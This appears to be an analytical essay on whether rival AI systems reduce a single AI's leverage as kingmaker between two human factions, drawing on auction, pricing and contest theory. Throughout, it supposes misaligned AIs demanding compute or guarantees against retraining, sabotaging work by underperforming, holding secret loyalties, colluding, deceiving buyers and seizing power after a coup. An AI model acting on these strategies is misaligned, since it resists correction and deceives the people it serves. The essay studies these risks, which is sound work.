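# Whether rival AI systems weaken an AI's power to decide between human factions

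## What gives an AI leverage between two rival factions

A kingmaker is a third party that is too weak to win a contest itself but can decide which of two nearly equal rivals wins. Small parties in hung parliaments are kingmakers, and so are neutral states that two alliances are courting. An AI system that is good enough at planning, weapons design or cyber operations could be one too. Two states, armies or firms might each conclude that they would win with the AI's help and lose if it helped the other side. Either would then offer a great deal for its help. The offer might be money for the company that runs the AI or, if the AI is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend), something the AI wants for itself.

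This assumes that only one such AI exists, but several companies already build systems of similar ability. If each human faction can turn to a comparable AI, the AIs may have to compete to be chosen, which should reduce what they can demand for their help. Or they may do better by agreeing on terms that both factions must accept. To judge how much leverage an AI loses to rivalry, we first need to know what a lone AI could get.

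### The third party between equals

The sociologist Georg Simmel described this position in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902) and called its holder the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. He saw that such a party needs only enough strength to give one side the upper hand, which is very little when the two sides are equal. In a parliament of 100 seats split 49, 49 and 2, the party with two seats decides every vote on which the others disagree. If the split is 60, 38 and 2, it has no such power because the largest party can win every vote alone.

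A third party can have leverage before the two rivals start fighting. Simmel's example is sixteenth-century England, which gave up seeking possessions on the continent and drew its influence from the mere possibility of joining France or Spain. He adds that power held only in reserve loses much of its effect, so the reserve has to be large. For an AI, this presumably means that both factions must already believe it would make a difference. The third party also loses its advantage as soon as the two rivals unite.

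### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each faction. Without AI, each wins with probability 0.5 and can expect 50. If only one faction has an AI, it wins with probability 0.9, so it can expect 90 and its rival 10. If both have equally good AIs, the advantages cancel and each can again expect 50. These figures are invented. Different ones would change the size of the results but not their pattern.

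Now suppose a single AI offers its help to only one side. If faction A buys, it expects 90. If A declines, the AI goes to faction B and A expects 10. So A would pay up to 80, and so would B. Half of that 80 comes from raising A's expected share from 50 to 90, and half from preventing a drop from 50 to 10. A party's leverage is the most it can demand for its help, given what the other side loses by going without. In general, with a prize of V and a probability p that the sole user of the AI wins, exclusive help can fetch V × (2p − 1). For a prize of 100, that comes to 20 if p is 0.6, and to the whole prize if the AI makes victory certain.

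The AI could also sell its help to both factions. If each expects the other to buy, each gets 50 with the AI and 10 without it, so each will pay up to 40. If both pay 40, the AI again collects 80, and each faction keeps 10 instead of the 50 it had before the AI arrived. The odds between the factions are unchanged.

It may seem odd that anyone would buy on those terms. Put the price at 39, a shade below the limit, and the choices look like this, with each faction's expected result after paying:

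| | B buys | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A buys | A 11, B 11 | A 51, B 10 |
| A refuses | A 10, B 51 | A 50, B 50 |

Whatever B does, A is 1 better off buying than refusing, and the same holds for B. So both buy and end with 11, although they would have had 50 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

### Auctions that harm the loser

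Auction theorists have studied buyers who pay partly to keep something from going to someone else. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts with the example of Ukraine, which inherited a large Soviet arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine was rewarded for agreeing to give them up instead of selling them. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

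Their model has one seller with one indivisible object. Each buyer would gain from owning it, but each purchase harms the other buyers. The seller announces and commits to a procedure, and the buyers then decide whether to take part. A buyer who stays out pays nothing but still suffers if a rival gets the object, so the seller's best threat is to give it to the rival who would hurt that buyer most. Faced with that threat, every buyer takes part. The most the seller can earn is the sum of the worst harms each buyer fears from a rival's purchase. If any buyer's gain exceeds the total harm its purchase does to the others, the seller can also earn the largest such excess.

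In the running example, each faction gains 40 if it is the only buyer and loses 40 if its rival is. The formula gives 40 + 40 + (40 − 40) = 80. Since the term in parentheses is zero, the AI does just as well by helping nobody and charging each faction 40 for its neutrality. This always holds in a contest over a fixed prize, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the AI's help made the struggle more destructive, the rival's loss would exceed the buyer's gain, and the AI would earn most by standing aside, as Ukraine did.

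An ordinary auction gives the same figure. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) showed that in a sealed-bid sale with two bidders, the winner pays at least what the object was worth to the loser. That value includes both the gain the loser missed and the harm it wanted to avert, which is again 40 + 40. But both models assume that only one buyer can have the object. Software can run on both sides at once, so the sale to both factions extends the models' logic and is not one of their results.

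The seller can collect at most 80, and several things can reduce that amount. First, A may not trust the seller to keep its word. After selling A exclusive help for 80, an AI could go on to B, which now stands at 10 and would pay another 40 to get back to 50. If A expects this, it will not pay 80. Selling openly to both sides requires no promise of exclusivity, so it looks like the more reliable way to collect. The seller also has to know what each faction stands to gain. When Jehiel and colleagues let buyers keep that information private, the seller had to leave them part of the surplus.

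The factions might also agree to boycott the AI. In the model, such a pact fails if the buyers cannot pay each other, because once A stays away, B can buy the help for a little under 40 and end with a little over 50. If they can pay each other, the outcome is less settled. Buyers can usually find a bargain among themselves that beats whatever the seller has announced, but a seller who anticipates the bargain can design a sale that gives one of them a reason to break it.

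### What an AI might ask for

A company that owns an AI can take its 80 in money. A misaligned AI bargaining for itself would want other things, most likely computing power. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI needs compute to run at all, whatever its goal, and that money and energy are almost as important. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein adds power and autonomy, on the familiar argument that they help with almost any goal. He proposes giving AIs legal protection, citizenship or even territory to prevent war between AIs and humans, and an AI with leverage could demand the same things in return for its support. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes letting AIs own their labour, which would give them an income.

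*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives the most detailed list of what an AI might want. In the short term, it might want reward, compute to use as it likes, or a promise that nobody will run copies of it on certain inputs. In the long term, it might want control over all future copies of itself, or a share of everything humanity goes on to own. How large a share it would want depends on its preferences. Some AIs might be nearly content with a millionth of the total, while others would value each additional unit as much as the last.

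In the example, the AI could ask for a share of the prize. If it helps both sides and takes 80 percent of the winner's prize, each faction gives up 40 in expectation and the AI receives 80 whichever side wins. But the winner hands over this share only after the contest, when it may no longer need the AI. The same *Notes* treat credibility as the main obstacle, since developers control most of what an AI can see and could fake the evidence of a promise. An AI that sees a 50 percent chance of a promise being kept would value a promised 80 at 40. This is a reason to expect an AI to demand things it can receive immediately and verify itself, with compute again first among them.

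An AI is in a much stronger position when two human parties bid against each other, but most writing on payments to AIs has only one human party making the offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs for help against later, more dangerous ones. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest version as money or compute in exchange for something verifiable, and reports that experts disagree on whether such deals are worth considering.

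An AI's leverage also depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away from every deal, because this sets the least it will accept. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes the extreme case of an AI that sees a 50 percent chance of taking over everything and values resources in proportion to their amount. That AI would stay peaceful only if it got more than half of all resources. Such an AI is itself a contestant, whereas the kingmaker in the example cannot win alone and has an outside option close to zero.

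### Copies, models and developers

"One AI" can mean one running copy, one model (the trained system all the copies come from) or one developer. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI agent called Claude that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether the user has dealt with one agent or eighteen. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six things an AI "self" could be, including the weights, the single instance, the lineage and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares views that locate the mind in each stretch of activity with a view that groups a model's instances by their shared character, and finds something strange in both.

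When both factions use copies of one model, the model's leverage depends on whether the copies share a goal and can act on it. Copies that each work for whoever instructs them, or that each pursue their own survival, are opponents, however alike they are. But if the model has a goal of its own that every copy shares, such as more compute for the model as a whole, the factions are dealing with one bargainer, the single seller of the worked example, even though each thinks it has its own AI. Neither the number of copies nor the number of separately trained models is therefore a reliable measure of competition, since copies of one model can be opponents and different models can share a goal.

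The developer's leverage is separate from the AI's. If the AI does as it is told, the developer sets the terms and collects the fee, and the AI has no bargaining power. The AI gains leverage of its own only if it can withhold its help, by refusing or by quietly working badly, and if nobody can quickly retrain or replace it. The developer and the AI can both have leverage at once, in which case they bargain over the same 80. A faction that has already paid the developer 40 would still fall from 50 to 10 if the AI stopped working, so the AI could demand up to 40 more. A faction that foresaw this would pay the developer less to begin with.

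The developer may also be a contender, or serve one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what happens when a few people have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It argues that different actors could hold each other in check if everyone had such capabilities, but predicts that access will narrow in two ways. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could leave few frontier projects or only one. Within a project, executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves on security grounds, and once AI does the research, they would no longer need to share those systems with human staff.

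People with such exclusive access don't need to buy anything. In the example's terms, they start at 90 and their rivals at 10. Forethought also describes AIs with secret loyalties, which would fully help whoever they secretly serve and underperform for everyone else, so two factions could appear to have equal AIs while the real odds were far from even. And if the plotters' own AI is deceptively misaligned, their coup might last only until the AI seized power for itself. Forethought's report advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

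### Four arrangements

Simmel's own broadest example of the *tertius gaudens* was the buying public, for whose custom many sellers compete. He added that a coalition among the sellers would reverse the relationship at once. Factions and AIs can stand in either relation, depending on how many AIs there are and whom each can serve. Four arrangements cover the main possibilities:

- One AI that either faction can hire, or both. This is the case worked out above, worth up to 80 to whoever sets the AI's terms.
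- Several AIs open to both sides. A faction that finds one too expensive can go to another, so a single refusal no longer drops it to 10, and price competition can begin.
- One AI tied to each side. Both factions have an AI, but neither can readily change to a different one. Such lock-in leaves each faction facing a single supplier, which in turn has only that faction to sell to.
- Several AIs that collude. They might fix a common price while serving whoever pays, or AIs already working for opposite sides might form an alliance at the expense of both.

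## Price competition between interchangeable AI suppliers

In the worked example, a lone AI could collect 40 from each faction because a faction that refused to pay fell from 50 to 10. If a second AI becomes available that is as capable as the first and equally open to both sides, a faction that finds one AI too expensive can hire the other.

### How undercutting works

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of competition in 1883, in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot had assumed that rival firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, and concluded that two firms would both sell above cost. Bertrand objected that firms choose prices. If their goods are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper firm, so each firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other.

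Suppose two AIs, X and Y, are supplied by rival developers that want money, and helping a faction costs the developer 1. Both developers charge 39 and each has one faction as a customer, for a profit of 38. If Y's developer cuts its price to 38, both factions switch to Y, and its developer makes 74. X's developer now has no customers, so it cuts its price to 37, wins both factions and makes 72. At any price above 1, one of the developers can gain by charging slightly less. The price cuts stop at 1, because a developer that charged less would lose money on every sale and one that charged more would have no customers.

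Both factions still buy, because they face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, and each ends with 49. They would still do better if they agreed to use no AI, but failing to agree now costs each 1 instead of 40. The AIs' combined revenue falls from 80 to 2, which only covers their costs.

A third AI would not lower the price any further. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to produce a result one would expect only in a crowded market. Many real markets with few sellers don't behave this way, usually because one of Bertrand's assumptions fails.

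### Buying both AIs to shut out a rival

A faction might try to hire both AIs instead of accepting an even contest. If A did so on exclusive terms and left one idle, B would have none, and A's expected share would rise from 50 to 90.

Suppose A has already signed X for 1. Y is the only AI left, so B will pay up to 40 for it, as it would have paid a lone AI. A must offer slightly more to get Y. It would then have spent a little over 41 for an expected 90, leaving just under 49. Hiring only X and letting B hire Y would have left A with 49, so buying Y makes A slightly worse off. The two options would be nearly tied at other odds too. In a contest over a fixed prize, A gains exactly what B loses when A shuts B out, so both will bid the same for the last AI.

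The margins are thin enough for a small cost to change the outcome. If Y saves its cost of 1 by sitting idle, it would rather take 39.50 from A than 40 from B, which would leave it only 39, and A would come out half a point ahead. The bigger obstacle is that X has little reason to sign for 1 if the last AI to sign can get 40. B needs only one of the two and can spend its 40 on whichever has the lower offer from A. To be sure of shutting B out, A has to offer each about 40, or about 80 in total, for a gain of 40.

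German telecom firms tried something similar in an auction described in *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004). Germany was selling twelve blocks of spectrum for third-generation mobile networks. Each winner had to buy two or three blocks, so there could be four, five or six winners. When only six bidders remained, the auction could have ended with a licence for each, at a total of DM 63 billion. But the four bidders that already ran networks kept bidding for extra blocks, which would have left fewer licences for newcomers. They eventually gave up, and the same six firms got licences for DM 35 billion more.

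Buying to exclude a rival can work in ordinary markets. In the model of Hoppe and colleagues, an established firm will outbid a newcomer for a licence if the licence's value to the firm, plus the profit it would lose to the newcomer, exceeds what the newcomer would earn. A monopolist often meets this condition because competition would lower prices and pass some of the monopoly profit to consumers, so the monopolist would lose more than the newcomer would gain. In a contest over a fixed prize, no consumers benefit, so the loss to one side equals the gain to the other.

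A's gain from shutting B out and B's loss stop being equal if the fighting damages the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and an even contest destroys a fifth of it while a lopsided one destroys nothing. If both factions have an AI, each expects 40 before paying for it. If A hires both AIs, X and Y, A expects 90 and B expects 10, so A gains 50 but B loses only 30. A can pay 30 for Y and 1 for X and end with 59, compared with 39 if each faction hires one AI for 1. But if both AIs hold out for 30, A pays 60 and ends with 30, so the plan still depends on signing one of them cheaply.

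Wealth matters more directly. If B is willing to pay 40 but can raise only 15, A can buy both AIs for about 15 each, even if both hold out, and end with 60. In this example, when both AIs hold out, buying them both is worthwhile for A only if B can raise less than about 20.

A buy-up makes no more sense when two AIs together help more than one, because the rival faction's bid rises too. If having both raised A's chance against an unaided B from 90 to 95 percent, A would gain 45 and B would lose 45. The ordinary price does change. Suppose a faction with two AIs beats a faction with one 60 percent of the time. Each faction then wants both, since giving one up would cut its chance from 50 to 40 percent. Each AI can charge each faction 10, because the other AI is already working there and can't take its place. The four fees add up to 40, half of what a lone AI could collect.

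The number of factions also matters. Suppose two allies want to keep a third faction from getting an AI, but each would prefer the other to pay. In the licence model, this reluctance sometimes lets a newcomer win when only one licence is for sale. When two are for sale, the two established firms can each buy one and share the cost of keeping the newcomer out. By the same logic, a second AI could make exclusion easier for the allies, provided each AI can have only one customer.

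A buy-up also has to last. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that firms would never buy patents merely to keep rivals out if the owners could later transfer them. An AI could undo a buy-up even more easily. Like a lone AI that has promised exclusivity, Y could take A's money and then sell to B as well, running the copy for B without A knowing.

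### What low prices depend on

The AIs must be equally good, because a better one can charge for even a small difference. They must also not collude. If the factions buy again every year, an AI that undercuts a shared price of 40 gains about 39 once but may lose 39 in every later year, so it has a reason not to undercut.

The factions must also be free to switch suppliers. Lock-in can prevent this, and so can a supplier's exclusive contract with the other faction. If A signs X exclusively for 1 and doesn't try to buy Y, B can buy only Y and may have to pay 40. A gains nothing directly, but the high price leaves B poorer and Y much richer. B can protect itself by agreeing a price with Y before A signs X.

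Each AI must also have the capacity to serve both factions. Copying software costs little, but running it takes chips, and a supplier may not have enough. If each AI can serve only one faction, it can't gain a second customer by undercutting its rival, so each charges 40 and together they collect the same 80 as the lone AI did.

Now suppose that X can serve both factions and Y only one. X can always charge 40 to the faction that Y can't serve, for a profit of 39. It will undercut Y only while serving both factions earns more than that, which requires a price above 20.50. Once the price falls to that level, X goes back to 40, Y raises its price to just below 40, and the undercutting starts again. The economist Francis Edgeworth described this kind of instability in the 1890s. A supplier that expects it may choose to build less capacity.

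### When the AI bargains for itself

A developer pays mostly for computing power and staff time. A misaligned AI that sets its own terms may give up almost nothing by helping, since someone else pays for the chips. It may even gain if the work brings something it wants, such as access to important computer systems. Two such AIs could undercut each other until both worked for nothing.

The cost of helping may also be high. Jehiel and colleagues allow for a seller that is harmed by who buys, and subtract that harm from the price it receives. Suppose X expects A to shut it down after a victory, and counts that as a loss of 20. If A can't hire anyone else, X's help raises A's chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent, which adds an expected loss of 8 to X's cost. But if Y will help A anyway, A's chance is 50 percent whatever X does, so X's cost is back to 1. Y may reason the same way, and then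 one of them helps a faction that both would prefer to see lose.

Autonomy is harder to bargain over than money. If X wants a guarantee against retraining and Y wants some computing power for its own use, a faction can still choose the demand it minds less. But a guarantee against retraining may be hard to scale down, so the AIs can't always undercut each other in small steps.

Some demands would also benefit both AIs, so the two would hold back from competing even without an agreement. Suppose X asks for a law protecting all AIs, worth 10 to each. Y gets that 10 if the faction hires X, so Y will compete for the job only if it can earn a fee above 11.

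### When buyers cannot check the help

Factions may not be able to tell whether two AIs are offering the same thing, because a capable AI could still do the job badly on purpose. A faction that hires such an AI could fall from 50 to 10, losing more than it could save by choosing the cheaper offer. Suppose A trusts X completely but thinks there is only a 75 percent chance that Y will really help. Y's help is then worth 30 to A instead of 40, so X can charge 10 more than Y and still get the job. Prices fall to cost only if buyers trust the AIs equally.

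Undercutting can itself look suspicious, because an AI secretly loyal to faction B would be willing to work for faction A for free to get a chance to sabotage it. When competition pushes prices down to cost, honest suppliers also have less reason to do good work, because they lose no profit if a dissatisfied customer leaves.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, cite George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of how markets can fail when people care about information that others hold. In Akerlof's best-known example, buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they pay only for average quality, and owners of good cars stop selling. A trustworthy AI that can't prove its reliability could be in the same position as those owners, especially if it costs more than a dishonest one.

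### The glove game

Bertrand assumed that sellers post prices and buyers choose. Cooperative game theory instead starts from what groups could achieve by making their own deals. Its central concept is the core, which Shapley and Shubik define as the set of outcomes "that no coalition can improve upon".

The usual classroom example is a market in gloves. One person has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a pair is worth 1. In the core, the owner of the left glove gets the whole 1. If one right-glove owner were getting 0.10 and the other nothing, the left-glove owner could offer 0.05 to the one getting nothing, and the two of them would be better off.

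In a glove market where factions are left gloves and AIs are right gloves, one AI facing two factions takes all the gains. Three AIs that can each serve one faction get nothing from two factions. When the numbers are equal, the core doesn't settle the price. *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) shows that any division is then stable as long as every pair splits its gains the same way. Two AIs that can each serve both factions count as four right gloves against two left ones, so they get nothing beyond their costs, as in Bertrand's model.

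The core is very sensitive to small imbalances. Modica's *Class notes on Cooperative Games* considers a market with one more right glove than left. In the core, all the right gloves are worth nothing. Adding two left gloves makes all the left gloves worth nothing instead, even in a market so large that two gloves hardly change it. The Shapley value is less extreme. It gives each player the average amount they add over all possible orders of arrival. With one left glove and two right ones, the left glove's owner gets two-thirds of a pair's value and each of the others gets one-sixth.

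The mathematician Michael Maschler had a different objection, which Apartsin and Holzman discuss. Suppose two traders have two left gloves each, and three traders have one right glove each. There is one left glove too many, so in the core the two owners of left gloves get nothing. But if either of them withdrew, the market could make only two pairs instead of three. Maschler preferred the bargaining set, which accounts for how players can answer threats against them, and which here allows the two owners anything up to 1.5 each. Two AIs that can each serve two factions are in this position if there are three factions. With only two factions, either AI could withdraw and the other could still serve both.

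The glove game also assumes that a pair is worth the same whatever other people do, which isn't true in a contest with a loser. Hiring X gives A an expected payoff of 90 if B has no AI, but only 50 if B has Y. The total prize is 100 however many AIs the factions hire.

For this reason, the running example has no stable division. Suppose the factions agree to use no AI and expect 50 each. A and the two AIs could do better together, with 89 to share after the cost of running one AI. A could take 60 and leave each AI 14.50. B, now at 10, could then offer A 65 to return to the original agreement, keeping 35 for itself. The AIs could respond by offering B 50 to join them against A.

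In the general case, no division of the 100 is stable. The two factions can secure all 100 by agreeing to use no AI, so a stable division would have to leave the AIs with nothing. But either faction could secure 89 together with the AIs, so each faction would need at least 89, and together they would need more than 100. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a related result for auctions, in which the core can be empty when a sale harms buyers left out of the deal. Predicting the outcome of a contest therefore requires rules about who can make offers and which promises are binding. The low prices in Bertrand's model come from one such set of rules, under which the AIs post prices separately and the factions choose between them.

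## How much a small capability lead is worth in a close contest

Undercutting drives the price of AI help down to cost only if the AIs are equally good. If X is better than Y, and Y's supplier is selling at cost, X's supplier can charge that cost plus what the extra quality is worth to the buyer. A firm that would earn 5 more with X than with Y will pay up to 5 more for it. In most markets a slightly better product is worth only slightly more, so a rival that is almost as good keeps the leader's price low.

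In a contest with one winner, a slightly stronger side may win everything. What the leading AI can demand for its support then depends on how much a small difference in strength changes a side's chance of winning.

### From strength to odds

Economists describe that relationship with a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into probabilities. The most common version is:

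p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is the probability that the first side wins, 1 − p is the probability that its rival wins, and x and y are their respective strengths. Strength can mean soldiers, money or effort, as long as both sides are measured on the same scale. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. If one side is twice as strong as the other, its odds of winning are 2 to 1 when m is 1, 4 to 1 when m is 2, and about 1,000 to 1 when m is 10. If the sides are equally strong, each has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever m is.

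Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a favour, such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, elections, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. He called m the "mass effect parameter" in that paper and "decisiveness" in later work, including *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to the formula. The most important is that the odds between two contestants don't depend on any third party's strength.

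Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review a derivation that gives m a more concrete meaning. Each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The less the random factors vary, the higher m is. The contest turns into a lottery as m approaches zero, and into an all-pay auction as m grows without limit. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

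### The price of a 10 percent lead

Suppose several equally good AIs are available to both factions, and competition keeps their price at cost, which is 1. Another AI, X, makes its user 10 percent stronger than any of them would. The factions are otherwise equal, and the prize is again worth 100.

If A has X and B has one of the others, A is 1.1 times as strong as B and wins with probability p. By the same formula as for a lone AI, exclusive use of X is worth 100 × (2p − 1) to either faction, on top of the ordinary price:

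- At m = 1, p is 0.524 and the lead is worth 4.8.
- At m = 10, p is 0.722 and the lead is worth 44.
- At m = 50, p is 0.992 and the lead is worth 98.

The lone AI in the original example could collect 80 because it raised its user's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. At m = 10, an AI has to make its user about 25 percent stronger to do that. If rivals appear whose users are only 10 percent weaker than the leader's, the leader can still collect 44, more than half of what it could collect without rivals.

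Like the lone AI, X can earn the same amount by selling to both factions, here by charging each 22 above cost. Each faction then ends with about 27, compared with 49 when all the AIs were equally good and 10 when there was only one.

So far the factions have been evenly matched. If A is instead twice as strong as B before either hires X, and m is still 10, A wins 99.96 percent of the time when it has X and 99.75 percent of the time when B has it. The same 10 percent lead is now worth about 0.2 percentage points. The table shows what exclusive use of X is worth at other starting points.

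| Before either hires X | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equal | 4.8 | 44 | 98 |
| A is 10 percent stronger | 4.8 | 37 | 50 |
| A is 25 percent stronger | 4.7 | 18 | 0.2 |
| A is twice as strong | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A small lead is worth a lot only when the contest is both close and decisive. The more decisive the contest, the more evenly matched the factions must be for it to count as close. At m = 50, X is worth nearly the whole prize to equal factions but almost nothing once A is 25 percent stronger, because a 10 percent lead can't close that gap.

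Decisive contests may also not stay close for long. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models rivals with no authority above them and finds that they can keep coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough. When a small advantage brings a large gain, whoever gets ahead can use the gain to get further ahead. Both factions may therefore badly need an AI with a small lead, but only for a short time.

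### Which contests are decisive

Military theory offers the clearest case for a high m. In Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, from the First World War, the side with the larger force (adjusted for fighting quality) always wins. Hirshleifer accepts that an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger, but he thinks the formula above fits best under idealised conditions, such as a uniform battlefield and full information.

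Where the losing side can retreat to a refuge, or the winner gets tired or distracted, he prefers a formula based on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio: p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))), where k has the same role as m. The value of a 10 percent lead then depends on the size of the forces. If k is 0.04 and the weaker side has 100 units, a 10 percent lead is 10 units, and it puts the stronger side's chance of winning 20 percentage points above its rival's. If the weaker side has 200 units, the same percentage lead is 20 units, and the gap is 38 points.

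Records of battles suggest that m is fairly low. Fitting the ratio formula to troop numbers in seventeenth-century European battles gives an m of about 0.7. Fitting it to estimates of each side's combat power in Second World War battles gives about 3.4. With a 10 percent lead, the stronger side's chance of winning would be about 3 percentage points higher than its opponent's in the first case and 16 points higher in the second.

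Troop numbers may not be the right comparison for an AI, though. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) summarises Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600. Raising the attacker's advantage in numbers from 2:1 to 3:1, for example, added only about 5 percentage points to its chance of winning. A one-step advantage in leadership added 45 points, and similar advantages in morale and intelligence added about 26 points each. Better technology had no detectable effect. An AI that plans well or predicts what the enemy will do might therefore matter more than one that improves weapons. But the historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, which may have inflated those results.

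A small lead can matter more in a single operation than in a battle. Suppose an attacker is racing to exploit a software flaw before the defender repairs it. If both know what to do and the work reliably takes about ten hours, an AI that is 10 percent faster finishes almost an hour earlier and nearly always wins. But if both are still searching for the flaw, and the chance of finding it stays the same from hour to hour, the faster AI finds it first only 52 percent of the time, which corresponds to an m of 1. Patent races could also fit either case, since Jia and colleagues list them among the uses of both the all-pay auction and a noisier formula.

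A small capability lead gives an AI much leverage over an election only if the parties know beforehand that the result will be extremely close. One extra vote is enough to win, but a better AI improves the campaign, and campaigning may change few votes. Suppose each campaign wins over 1 percent of voters, and the better AI raises that to 1.1 percent for its side, which moves the margin by 0.1 points. If the race is otherwise expected to be even and the forecast has a typical error of 3 points, moving the better AI from one side to the other changes each side's chance of winning by less than 3 percentage points. If the typical error is only 0.1 points, the change is about 68 percentage points.

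An employer who promotes the best performer faces a similar problem. Lazear and Rosen's 1981 model of such tournaments adds random noise to each worker's effort, so a slightly better worker often loses. The better worker would win more often if the employer measured performance more accurately.

A small AI lead is worth least in a long war of supply. Fighting strength also depends on factories, fuel, training and much else, so an AI that is 10 percent better may make its side only 1 percent stronger overall. At m = 10, that reduces the value of the lead from 44 to 5. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models each battle as an all-pay auction and the war as a tug-of-war between two teams. He finds that the war as a whole follows Tullock's formula, which leaves the weaker side some chance of winning even though individual battles are decisive.

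### Ignorance, luck and time

These prices assume that both factions are sure of the 10 percent lead, but they may be unable to measure it in advance. Uncertainty usually reduces the price without eliminating it. If both factions think X is as likely to be 10 percent better as to be no better, they will pay up to 22 for exclusive use at m = 10, half of what they would pay if they were sure. If they think X is as likely to be 10 percent worse as 10 percent better, they will pay nothing extra.

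The factions may also not know how evenly matched they are. Jia and Skaperdas note that a side's total military capacity can't be observed directly. This uncertainty affects the price in the same way as luck. Suppose the stronger side always wins, but the factions' estimate of the ratio between their strengths has a typical error of about 18 percent. They will then value a lead roughly as if m were 10. They would value it as if m were 50 only if the error were under 4 percent. Few rivals know each other's strength that precisely, so a price near 98 seems unlikely unless both sides can measure their relative strength closely.

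Luck lowers m by definition, and most real contests involve a lot of it, but a larger lead can make up for it. At m = 1, an AI that makes its user 2.6 times as strong is worth 44 percentage points, the same as an AI that gives a 10 percent lead at m = 10. Even a small advantage can be valuable if the prize is large, since 4.8 percent of the value of controlling a country is a great deal of money.

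Luck can also average out over time, so an advantage that lasts can be more decisive in a long war than in any single battle. Suppose m is only 1 for each battle, and a war ends when one side is ten victories ahead. The chance of winning the war then follows the contest formula with an m of 10. A side that is 10 percent stronger wins 52 percent of the battles but 72 percent of the wars.

X's advantage may not last. The war in this example takes just over 90 battles on average. If the other AIs catch up with X after the first ten, exclusive use of X is worth 4.8 instead of 44. A supplier with a brief lead therefore has the most leverage over a contest that will be settled before other AIs catch up. If both factions can wait, the price of X's help should fall towards cost. But neither can safely wait alone, because an opponent that has hired X has a strong reason to force a decision while the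 lead lasts.

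## Dependence that rival suppliers do not remove

Competition reduces what an AI can demand for its help because a faction can switch to another AI. A faction that can use only its current AI gains nothing from this competition. Even a faction that can switch freely may be unable to give up AI altogether while its rival still has it.

### One AI tied to each side

Suppose faction A can use only X, faction B can use only Y, and neither AI can work for anyone else. Economists call each pair a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller. X can demand up to 40 from A, and Y can demand up to 40 from B. Together they can collect up to 80, the same as a single AI serving both factions.

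That is the most they can get. X costs its developer 1 to run, and any price between 1 and 40 leaves both X's developer and A better off than they would be without a deal. If they bargain equally well, they split the gain of 39 evenly and the price is 20.50. The two AIs then collect 41, about half the maximum.

Most factions will probably choose among several AIs at first, then become dependent on the one they use. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation", in which the winner of the first contract gains a lasting advantage over its rivals. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) traces the advantage to specific assets, which are worth more within one relationship than outside it. A faction acquires such assets when its staff learn how an AI behaves, its engineers connect the AI to secret databases and its commanders find out which advice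 they can trust.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard example. The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner is still better off accepting. The owner can also threaten to remove the press, and a publisher with a newspaper to print may then have to pay more than $5,500. Economists use the term hold-up when one party waits until the other has committed itself and then demands better terms. It can happen even if many press owners competed for the original contract.

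### What a switching cost is worth

Most dependence is less complete. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. Suppose A must spend 5 to move from X to Y, and Y charges 1. Switching would cost A 6 in total, so X can charge just under 6. Its rent, the payment above cost, is just under 5. If B is in the same position, the two AIs together collect about 10 in rent, compared with 78 if neither faction could switch.

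The rent rises with the switching cost until that cost reaches 39. Beyond that point A would rather do without AI than switch, so X's price stays at 40.

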